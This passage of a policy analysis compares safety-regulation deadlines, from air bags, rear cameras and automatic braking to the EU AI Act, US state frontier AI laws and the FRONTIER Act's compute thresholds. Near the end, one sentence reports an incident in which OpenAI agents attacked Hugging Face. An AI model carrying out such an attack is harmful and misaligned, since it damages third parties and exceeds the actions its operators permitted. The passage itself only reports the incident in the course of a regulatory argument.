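The old airbags were in 39 percent of cars in use in 1999 and still in 17 percent in 2012, more than a decade after carmakers stopped fitting them. The equipped-share formula also applies to a fault, which leaves the fleet only as fast as people scrap the affected cars, unless someone repairs them.

Overall, air bags were still clearly worth having. Kahane's figure of 42,856 lives saved is already net of the added risk to children, and the deaths investigators attributed to the bags equal less than 1 percent of that number. But the net figure doesn't show that the benefit went mostly to adults while the harm fell heavily on children. A slower ramp would have exposed fewer children while investigators gathered cases, but it would also have saved fewer adults. Testing with child dummies from the start would have been much better. When a device is immature, a regulator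 should worry at least as much about whom the tests leave out as about the yearly phase-in percentages.

### Whether drivers take the gain back

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the early federal standards had not reduced road deaths. In his account, drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so when a safer car makes a crash less harmful to them, they drive less carefully, and part of the added danger falls on people outside the car.

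Peltzman fitted a statistical model to US death rates from before the standards and used it to predict the rates for 1966 to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new devices, yet the actual totals were close to his prediction. Fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than the model predicted, as his theory suggested.

His test came very early. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology prevented only about 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because many older cars were still in use. An effect that small was hard to detect in seven years of national totals, especially while the baby boomers were learning to drive.

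The estimate of 613,501 lives saved assumes that drivers do not change their behaviour, so it cannot show whether they offset safety gains by taking more risks. The stability control study is more useful because it counts real crashes. Any extra crashes from riskier driving would have reduced the measured benefit, yet fatal single-vehicle crashes still fell by 38 percent in cars and 56 percent in light trucks. Kahane also found that collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the vehicle fell by 5.9 percent for cars and rose by 10.7 percent for light trucks, though either change could have been due to chance. These results rule out a complete offset for stability control, but not a small increase in harm to pedestrians. Webb's estimate is less informative on this question because her model holds travel speed constant, which excludes the most obvious way for a driver to take more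 risk.

Stability control may also be an easy case, because it often intervenes without the driver noticing, and people can hardly take advantage of protection they don't know about. Studies of more familiar devices have had mixed results. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by much less than NHTSA's figure, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), by Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering, followed drivers in Washington State and found that air bags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on their collisions or injuries. It concluded that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips.

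The long-run record makes it hard to believe that riskier driving cancelled out the combined benefit of all the safety devices. Kahane divides the occupant death rate per mile into a part due to vehicle technology and a part due to everything else, including how people drive. Between 1983 and 2012, the index for vehicle technology fell by about half, from 87 to 44. If riskier driving had fully offset that improvement, the index for everything else would have roughly doubled. Instead it fell from 51 to 43. Better roads, better medicine and less drunk driving helped to lower it, so riskier driving could still have offset part of the benefit.

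## How industry lobbying and missing standards move deadlines

Delaying a vehicle safety standard leaves more cars without the required device for as long as they stay in use. US regulators have still delayed safety deadlines many times, and European lawmakers delayed part of the AI Act in 2026. Some delays gave engineers time to solve a real problem or officials time to write a test that firms needed, while others mostly helped the firms that had prepared least.

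### Air bags

The fight over the air bag rule lasted the longest. White (1983), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in which the government imposed, amended, withdrew, reimposed and again withdrew the requirement.

The first version of FMVSS 208, in 1967, only required carmakers to install seat belts, and people did not wear them. So in 1969 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, proposed requiring passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could use air bags or automatic belts, which are fixed to the door and need no buckling.

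| Decision | Timetable for passive restraints |
|---|---|
| 1972 | All new cars from August 1975 |
| 1975 | All new cars from August 1976 |
| 1976 | No date |
| 1977 | Large cars from model year 1982, all cars by model year 1984 |
| April 1981 | Large cars delayed to September 1982 |
| Late 1981 | Requirement withdrawn |
| 1984 | A first share from September 1986, all cars from September 1989 |

Carmakers' choices did much to weaken the rule. Until August 1975 they could fit either passive restraints or ordinary belts with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people buckled up. Most chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself a veto over any later passive-restraint standard. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable, but he suspended the requirement because he expected the public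 to resist, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and set the 1977 timetable.

In 1981 a new secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question because the car industry was in financial trouble, but NHTSA withdrew the requirement for a different reason. In 1977 it had expected air bags in 60 percent of new cars. Manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and people could detach most of those belts and leave them off for good. Because manufacturers had chosen the weakest device the rule allowed, NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little.

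In June 1983, the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's decision to drop the standard. It reasoned that if detachable belts were useless, the agency should at least have considered requiring air bags. Justice White held that an agency must justify dropping a safety standard by the same test as adopting one, with reasons that fit the evidence. He also remarked that the industry had fought something like a regulatory war against the air bag for nearly a decade and lost.

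Manufacturers had spent several years preparing for the 1977 timetable, but once the government withdrew the rule, they had little reason to continue. In August 1982 an appeals court set a new compliance date of September 1983 and asked NHTSA whether it was achievable. Relying on what manufacturers told it, the agency answered that they could not comply before September 1985. Their lack of preparation had become a reason to allow two more years, whereas the first postponement had been for one.

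The Justice Department described the 1984 compromise in *State of New York, et al., Petitioners v. Elizabeth Dole*, a brief defending it in court. Each manufacturer had to equip 10 percent of its cars with automatic restraints from September 1986, 25 percent from 1987, 40 percent from 1988 and all of them from 1989. A car counted as one and a half cars if it protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt, which in practice meant an air bag. A firm building a million cars could therefore meet the first step by putting automatic belts in 100,000 of them or air bags in about 67,000.

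The timetable also let the whole requirement lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed seat-belt laws of a specified kind by April 1989. To avoid the requirement, carmakers funded a campaign group, Traffic Safety Now, that lobbied state legislatures for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the criteria, so the requirement stayed in force. The belt laws saved so many lives in the mid-1980s that the campaign probably improved safety more in those years than the requirement did.

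Congress ended manufacturers' choice of device in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991. The act required front air bags for the driver and passenger in 95 percent of a manufacturer's cars from September 1996 and in all of them from September 1997. The requirement then extended to light trucks. Most new cars already had these air bags before September 1996.

The one good technical reason for caution was that air bags had trouble protecting people who were out of position, especially small children. The department noted this in 1984 when it declined to require air bags in every car, and air bags later killed children who were out of position. But the big postponements of 1976 and 1981 were based on public resistance and the industry's finances, and the years of delay did not produce a crash test with a child dummy.

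### Rear cameras

The delay in requiring rear cameras came before the manufacturers' compliance period began. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, signed in February 2008, is named after a two-year-old whose father backed over him in their driveway. Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a rule on what drivers must be able to see behind them, and gave manufacturers up to four more years to comply. On that schedule, every new light vehicle would have complied by early 2015.

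NHTSA proposed a rule on backup cameras in December 2010. The final version was due the following February, but Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood used a provision in the law to postpone it repeatedly. The main difficulty was cost, since a camera and screen are expensive relative to the number of deaths they prevent. In 2013 safety groups and parents who had run over their own children sued to force a decision. NHTSA issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before a federal appeals court was due to hear the case. It covered 10 percent of each manufacturer's vehicles from May 2016, 40 percent from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018.

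Manufacturers got their four years of lead time, and the cameras reached the public about three years late. Congress had counted the lead time from the final rule, so each month the department lost moved the compliance date back by a month. Counting from the final rule protects firms from having to build to a rule they have not seen, but it also lets anyone who wants a later compliance date get one by slowing the rule down.

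### Automatic braking: a pledge, then a rule

A voluntary commitment to automatic braking came first. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised NHTSA and IIHS that at least 95 percent of their vehicles would have automatic braking. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000. IIHS reported on 2 December that Stellantis, the last to finish, had met the 2026 target.

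The pledge set a low standard. A system passed if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. A car could approach a stationary target at 25 miles an hour, hit it at 15 and still pass. Many current systems do much better, which IIHS attributes partly to its own ratings, which it has made stricter over time.

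In the preamble to its 2024 rule, FMVSS 127, NHTSA explained why the pledge was not enough. About 90 percent of light vehicles built in 2022 had some automatic braking, but most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above those in the pledge's tests. Only about 65 percent of new vehicles met the stricter tests in the government's safety ratings. The agency also noted that stability control and rear cameras had reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while it relied on ratings to encourage them. *Petition for Review* (Saharsky, Jones and Nguyen-Dang, 2025) later brought the rule before a court.

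FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, requires vehicles to avoid all contact in its track tests, including those at 62 miles an hour and those in the dark. Congress ordered a braking rule in 2021 but let the Department of Transportation set the compliance date. Nearly everyone who commented on the department's 2023 proposal wanted a different date.

| Source | Lead time after the final rule |
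|---|---|
| Consumer Reports, a testing organisation | One year, or two for pedestrians in the dark |
| NHTSA's 2023 proposal | Three years, or four for the harder night tests |
| NHTSA's 2024 rule | Just over five years, for everything |
| Honda, Mitsubishi, Nissan and the main trade group | Seven years or more |
| NHTSA's November 2026 proposal | Just over seven years, for everything |

Volkswagen and Porsche asked for a phase-in that would require a rising percentage of vehicles to comply. Bosch, which supplies braking systems, suggested phasing in the proposed requirements by speed, because it thought they were achievable up to about 37 miles an hour and wanted more time for higher speeds. NHTSA chose a single deadline of 1 September 2029, with one more year for small manufacturers, final-stage manufacturers and alterers. It reasoned that five years would let most firms add the system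 during a normal redesign, and that many vehicles would comply before the deadline.

The trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. In November the agency clarified some of the tests and refused the main requests. On 17 January 2025 Saharsky and colleagues filed the Alliance's lawsuit. Three days later the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) then moved the effective date of the November amendments to 20 March but did not change the 2029 compliance date.

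*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the department asked the court in February 2025 to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and that nobody objected. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was drafting a two-year extension. NHTSA announced the proposal on 24 November 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the legal deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA has taken comments and issued a final rule. If the extension becomes final, the industry will have the seven years it asked for in 2023.

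### The argument over 2031

The manufacturers object mainly to the "no contact" requirement. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 50 metres from 62. At the higher speed, the system must therefore detect a stopped car about six times as far away, where its sensors are less reliable, and brake hard based on that detection. Waiting for a more reliable detection may cause the car to fail the test, but braking early will sometimes mean braking for no reason, perhaps with a truck close behind. The rule includes two track tests for false braking, but they cannot cover everything a car meets on the road.

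The Alliance also disputed the evidence that carmakers could comply. In NHTSA's tests of model year 2023 vehicles, only one avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario with a vehicle ahead, and it still failed some runs under the hardest conditions. The petitioners wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 miles an hour, or to pass a car that succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. They also wanted drivers to be able to turn the system off. When the agency refused, the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision disastrous and said it would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety.

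NHTSA (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the same car. The car had come close to meeting the rule even though its maker had not designed it to, and it cost less than the average new vehicle. Other cars were improving fast. In IIHS tests at 43 miles an hour, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run rose from 10 percent in model year 2023 to 56 percent in 2024. The agency also said the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, so it can adopt a rule before any existing car passes every test.

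Two years later its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." The agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 vehicles had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It published no pass rates with the announcement and asked the public for data on false braking and on whether the rule is practicable.

These tests are weaker evidence than they look, because manufacturers had probably settled most of the design of their 2025 models before NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024. A near pass by a car not designed for the standard is some evidence that the standard is achievable, but a failure is little evidence of what the manufacturer could do by 2029.

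NHTSA's cost estimate is hard to reconcile with either of its dates. In 2024 the agency expected most vehicles to comply through better software and only about 5 percent to need another sensor. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a summary for Congress by its audit office, put the cost at around $23 a vehicle. Yet the agency justified the five-year lead time by citing the expense of redesigning equipment outside the normal cycle. The Alliance argued that the electronics in many existing vehicles might not handle the extra sensors and processing. That, if true, would be a good reason for more time, but it would also mean that $23 is far too low. If $23 is about right, it is hard to see why manufacturers need until 2031.

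Safety groups called the extension unnecessary. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, spoke for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups. She noted that the industry had been given more than five years to comply, that nearly three remained, and that 90 percent of new cars already had some form of the technology. She also found it odd that the department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. Her point about the time remaining is the strongest, because the 90 percent includes systems that only meet the pledge, and driverless cars usually carry more sensors than an ordinary family car.

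### What two more years could cost

NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent 362 deaths over the whole life of one model year's vehicles, 124 in rear-end crashes and 238 among pedestrians. The agency sometimes gives this as a yearly figure, but the annual saving would approach 362 only once nearly every vehicle on the road met the standard. A two-year delay would therefore mean 724 more deaths over the life of the affected cars. If the benefit is spread evenly over 15 years, fewer than 50 of those deaths would come before September 2031.

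The total depends on how many vehicles would have met the standard in each year. If c(m) is the complying share of vehicles built in production year *m* with a 2029 deadline, and d(m) is the share with a 2031 deadline, the number of lives lost is

362 × Σ [c(m) − d(m)]

The table compares an invented case in which every manufacturer lets its plans slip by two years with another in which only the slowest manufacturers do.

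| Production year (from September) | 2029 deadline | 2031 deadline, all plans slip | 2031 deadline, only the slowest slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2027 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 2028 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 2029 | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| 2030 | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| 2031 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lives lost | | 724 | 109 |

When all plans slip, two full model years of benefits are lost (2 × 362, or 724 lives), however gradually firms would have complied. Vehicles that would have met the standard early reduce this loss only if they would still do so with the later deadline. Injuries scale in the same way, from about 7,300 to 48,600.

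NHTSA estimated the rule's cost against a baseline in which every new vehicle has automatic braking but no standard governs its performance. If it measured the lives saved against the same baseline, as it presumably did, the 362 already excludes what existing systems achieve, and subtracting them again would be a mistake. If it used a baseline with less automatic braking, the loss from delay is smaller. Both totals in the table also treat a car that fails one test as getting no benefit from the rule, even though a system that stops at 55 miles an hour but not at 62 would prevent most of the same crashes. However, NHTSA describes its figure as a minimum.

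The delay seems more likely to cause deaths in the low hundreds than 724, since manufacturers were already under pressure from ratings and competition to improve their systems. If rushed systems would have killed people by braking for no reason, those deaths should also be subtracted, but no one has published an estimate of them. The delay would save manufacturers and buyers at most about $708 million, twice the rule's annual cost of $354 million. NHTSA valued the net benefit of each complying model year at $5.8 billion or more.

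### When the test is missing

Firms have a better claim to more time when officials have not told them how to comply. A small example from 2025 is the New Car Assessment Program, which gives new cars their government safety ratings. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian protection and several driver-assistance features from model year 2026. According to Shepardson (2025), a group representing nearly all major carmakers complained in April that the agency had not published its procedures for testing how well a car's body protects a pedestrian it hits. In September NHTSA (2025) put off the changes by one model year. The complaint was fair, but as Shepardson describes it, it concerned only that test, and the agency also postponed ratings for blind-spot warning, lane keeping and automatic braking for pedestrians.

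The EU's AI Act had the same problem on a much larger scale. Its high-risk duties cover AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI that acts as a safety part in products such as medical devices and machinery. They are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. Lawmakers had set the high-risk duties to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for the products. They expected Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn broad duties such as accuracy and human oversight into detailed technical standards well before then. A firm that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards in 2025 but missed the date.

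In an open letter in July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had already asked the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. The letter also covered the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission kept to its August 2025 date for those.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the high-risk dates to the standards, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The duties for sensitive uses would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and those for products twelve months after. If the confirmation never came, the duties would apply in December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and the member states rejected the link to standards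 and made those two dates fixed. The omnibus they adopted in 2026 therefore gave firms 16 more months for sensitive uses and 12 for products, even if the standards arrive early.

The link would have kept the delay from outlasting its cause, but no firm could have planned around a date that depended on a future decision in Brussels. Many of the experts on the standards committees also work for companies that the duties will cover, so the link, like the rear-camera law, would have given those who wanted more time a reason to work slowly. A fixed date removes that incentive, though some of the delay may turn out to be unnecessary.

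Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, objected that the omnibus retreated from protections lawmakers had already agreed on. People denied a job or loan by an AI system go longer without those protections, and firms that had prepared for August 2026 gain nothing from having done so. A later date also increases the number of older systems that the Act mostly exempts. The missing standards explain only part of the delay. A firm needs a standard to know whether its system is accurate enough, but it can keep records, assign someone to oversee the system and examine its training data without one.

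### Lobbying over American frontier AI laws

American technology companies have mostly tried to stop state AI laws from applying at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. A ten-year pause would have had nearly the same effect as blocking the laws permanently, because ten years is several times longer than chatbots have been in wide use.

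The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. Technology trade groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's frontier AI law and delayed its start to 1 January 2027. It is hard to know how much of the delay the lobbying caused, because disclosure forms generally show which bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not what date it asked for. The state also needed time to set up an office to oversee the law.

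California's own law took effect only about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. The main duty was to publish and follow a safety framework, and the largest developers already had one. They would have had difficulty arguing that they needed much longer to do the same in New York.

### Telling needed time from rewarded delay

A regulator usually knows less about a product than the firm asking for more time. In 1982 NHTSA repeated the manufacturers' statement that they could not comply before 1985. It did better with stability control because it could check each schedule against manufacturers' production plans. Such plans, supplier contracts and dated test results are harder to tailor to an argument than a letter from a trade association.

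Each firm's results are more useful than the average. If no manufacturer can pass a test and scores have stopped improving despite serious work, the technology is probably not ready. If some pass with ordinary, moderately priced cars while others lag, the cause is more likely to be the lagging firms' effort or product planning, and an extension takes away the advantage that the others paid for. For automatic braking, the results up to model year 2024 fit the second case better, though Morrison's remark implies that progress has since slowed. NHTSA could settle the question by publishing the 2025 results for each manufacturer and test alongside earlier years' results.

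A delay can also be broader than the reasons given for it. NHTSA's reasons for 2031 concern high speeds and darkness, but the proposal would also postpone the daylight and low-speed tests, which Bosch thought achievable on the original three-year timetable. The agency has been more selective in other rules. In its side-impact rule, it delayed only the hardest part of the speed range. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave manufacturers one more year before they had to expand the pre-crash data that event data recorders store, then phased in the requirement over four years instead of moving everything to the last date.

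A small firm waiting for a committee in Brussels to write a missing standard deserves more sympathy than a large firm whose staff sit on the committee. But it is fair to ask both to show the work that did not depend on the standard. If a firm has its records and risk assessments in order and lacks only a pass mark, the missing standard has delayed it. A firm with nothing to show would probably have been late anyway.

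## Which AI models and developers the laws cover, and from what date

The frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly have fixed start dates, but whether a developer has any obligations on those dates depends on how each law defines the models and companies it covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that governments were converging on the broad outlines but still disagreed about definitions and scope.

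### What can trigger a duty

Most of these laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For pre-training, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 trillion weights that reads 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. With 300 billion weights and the same data, it needs about 3 × 10²⁵.

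A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows early which duties to prepare for. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and a small model can gain much of a larger model's ability by training on its answers.

Many laws also set a size threshold for developers, measured by revenue or spending, to avoid burdening start-ups and universities. A revenue threshold does not cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing on sale yet, however capable its research models are.

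A trigger based on capability, such as whether a model can give real help with a biological weapon, would be more direct. But the developer finds out whether its model qualifies only after building it, and usually runs the tests itself, so a firm that tests less thoroughly may have fewer duties.

A law also needs to specify which event triggers a duty. Release has a definite date that outsiders can see, but a company may use a model for months without releasing it. The start of internal use is harder to date because researchers try out unfinished versions throughout training. A modification trigger covers models that change after release, provided the law defines which changes count.

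### The rules so far

| Law | Who | Main duties | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Firms that place such a model on the EU market (as a guide, one that took more than 10²³ operations) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | From 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Firms whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the Commission designates | All of the above, plus risk assessment and reduction, incident reports and security | Same dates |
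| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports | From 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same firms, if revenue passed $500 million in the previous year | All of the above, plus a safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use | From 1 January 2026 |
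| New York RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety duties closely related to California's and New York's | Legislature passed it by June 2026 |

Models already on the EU market in August 2025 have longer to comply. EU law also covers many more models than the state laws do. The 300-billion-weight model in the example above would face the heavier EU duties but would not be covered by California's law.

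Crossing the EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

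### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

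The bill has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training with rewards) as well as the original training run. Any company that has trained a model above the threshold, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier must meet the duties of that tier and of those below it.

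| Duty | Tier | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, with no waiting period after enactment |
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, through a channel that officials must set up within 180 days |
| Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration | Large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |
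| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months by default, through another channel due within 180 days |
| Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large | One year after officials license the first verifier with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |

Because a developer must meet both financial tests, a laboratory that spends $3 billion but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier. It must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, but it does not need a framework. The bill and California's law would also classify some firms differently. A company with $300 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would be large only under the bill, while one with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million of AI spending over the same period would be large only under California's law.

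If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, developers that were already large would have needed a framework by 1 March 2028. A developer that first qualified on 1 October 2027 would have had the same deadline, because its 90 days would have ended earlier, on 30 December. One that first qualified on 1 June 2028 would have had until 30 August. Newcomers would have had less time because the rules would already have existed when they qualified, and a firm can see its spending approach $1 billion well in advance.

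A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. In the example, all three sets of rules would be due by 28 August 2027, about six months before the first frameworks.

If the official were late, the date for frameworks would not move, so developers would have less time to prepare. The one-year period for the verifier requirement, however, starts with the first licence, and the bill sets no date for that licence. Official delay would postpone this duty for the largest developers, just as NHTSA's late rule postponed rear cameras. By contrast, a developer that changed a model in the first six months might have to decide, before the criteria existed, whether it needed a transparency report.

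The Under Secretary could later raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to duties that arise from then on. A developer that failed to publish a report in March would still be in breach even if a higher threshold took effect in July.

### New models, modified models and routine updates

The bill requires a large developer's framework to cover all its frontier models, no matter when it released them, but requires transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models.

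In the example, a model from 2026 would come under its developer's framework by March 2028. The developer would have to assess whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk, secure its weights if they were not public, and be ready to respond to incidents. It would not have to publish a report unless it substantially modified the model. This spares developers from writing up releases that predate the law, but the public may learn little about an older model that many people still use.

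The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, because it requires a published assessment for changes that make an assessment necessary. The Under Secretary's criteria would have to specify which changes qualify.

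For high-risk systems, such as hiring software, the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the rules in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines depend on who makes the change. Further training by the original developer does not create a new model, but the developer must keep its risk assessment up to date. Another firm that modifies the model takes on duties of its own if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

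| Change | FRONTIER Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model | New report if the option makes a risk assessment necessary | Same model, but the developer may have to update its assessment. Customers take on duties only above the one-third mark |
| The developer releases the weights of a hosted model | Almost certainly a new report | Same model, with an updated assessment |
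| A routine update corrects errors and improves the tone of answers | No report | Same model, probably with no new assessment |
| An update makes the model much better at finding software flaws | Unclear | Same model, with an updated assessment |

Releasing weights is the easiest case to judge under the bill, because the developer gives up control of the model. Fine-tuning options are harder. The added risk may be small if the developer screens customers' training data and tests the results, but an option that lets customers train away the model's refusals may be nearly as serious as a weight release.

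The last row of the table shows a weakness in the bill's definition of "substantial modification". The definition refers to how a developer deploys a model, but a developer can retrain a hosted model extensively without changing how customers access it. The Under Secretary could address this by treating the retrained model as a new model. The bill also uses the phrase when it adds up training compute. There it must mean further training, because opening a model to more users requires no training.

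A series of small updates may also produce a much more capable model, even if each update is too minor to count on its own. Comparing each version with the last one the developer assessed, instead of with the version just before it, would detect the combined change.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic disclosed this on 4 December, the day it published its internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The count includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so the American laws' broad way of adding up compute would not bring these models within their scope. A reply noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could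 have used more, since the company said only "most".

A company with any model above the 10²⁶ threshold is a frontier developer, and one of Anthropic's size needs a safety framework. But the law requires that framework to cover only the models above the threshold, and it requires no transparency report on the company's other models, even if one of them is more capable than a rival's larger model. A developer that kept every model below 10²⁶ would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act or California's law.

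According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked a site where people share AI models, because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules that would mainly burden others.

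Lowering the threshold once would help only for a while. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ kᵗ

and the time it takes to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is ln 10 ÷ ln *k*. That is 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually and 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then miss models as capable as those that 10²⁶ misses today.

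The EU can lower its threshold in response to gains in efficiency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must take those gains into account but may only raise the threshold, and the review every two years considers only whether an increase is warranted. The sponsors may have worried that cheaper computing would push ever more companies over a fixed line, including some whose models were no longer near the frontier. That concern is fair, but the size tests already exempt small firms from the most expensive duties. A power to move the threshold in either direction would address both this concern and gains in efficiency.

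Another possibility is to measure the model itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace their work by pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.

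A legal trigger based on loss would catch an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold misses. But it would not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Regulators would also have to specify the text that every developer uses to measure loss.

A simpler fix for large developers, which already have to assess their models, would be for a regulator to extend the duties to any model that performs about as well as one above the compute threshold, even if it took less computing to train. Firms could still use the threshold to decide when to start preparing, but they could no longer leave out their most efficient models.

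Wherever the compute threshold is set, officials would need figures from the developers. Competition leads AI companies to keep their training compute secret, and Anthropic disclosed its figures only after most of the year's releases. Outside estimates had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have wrongly placed some models above the threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

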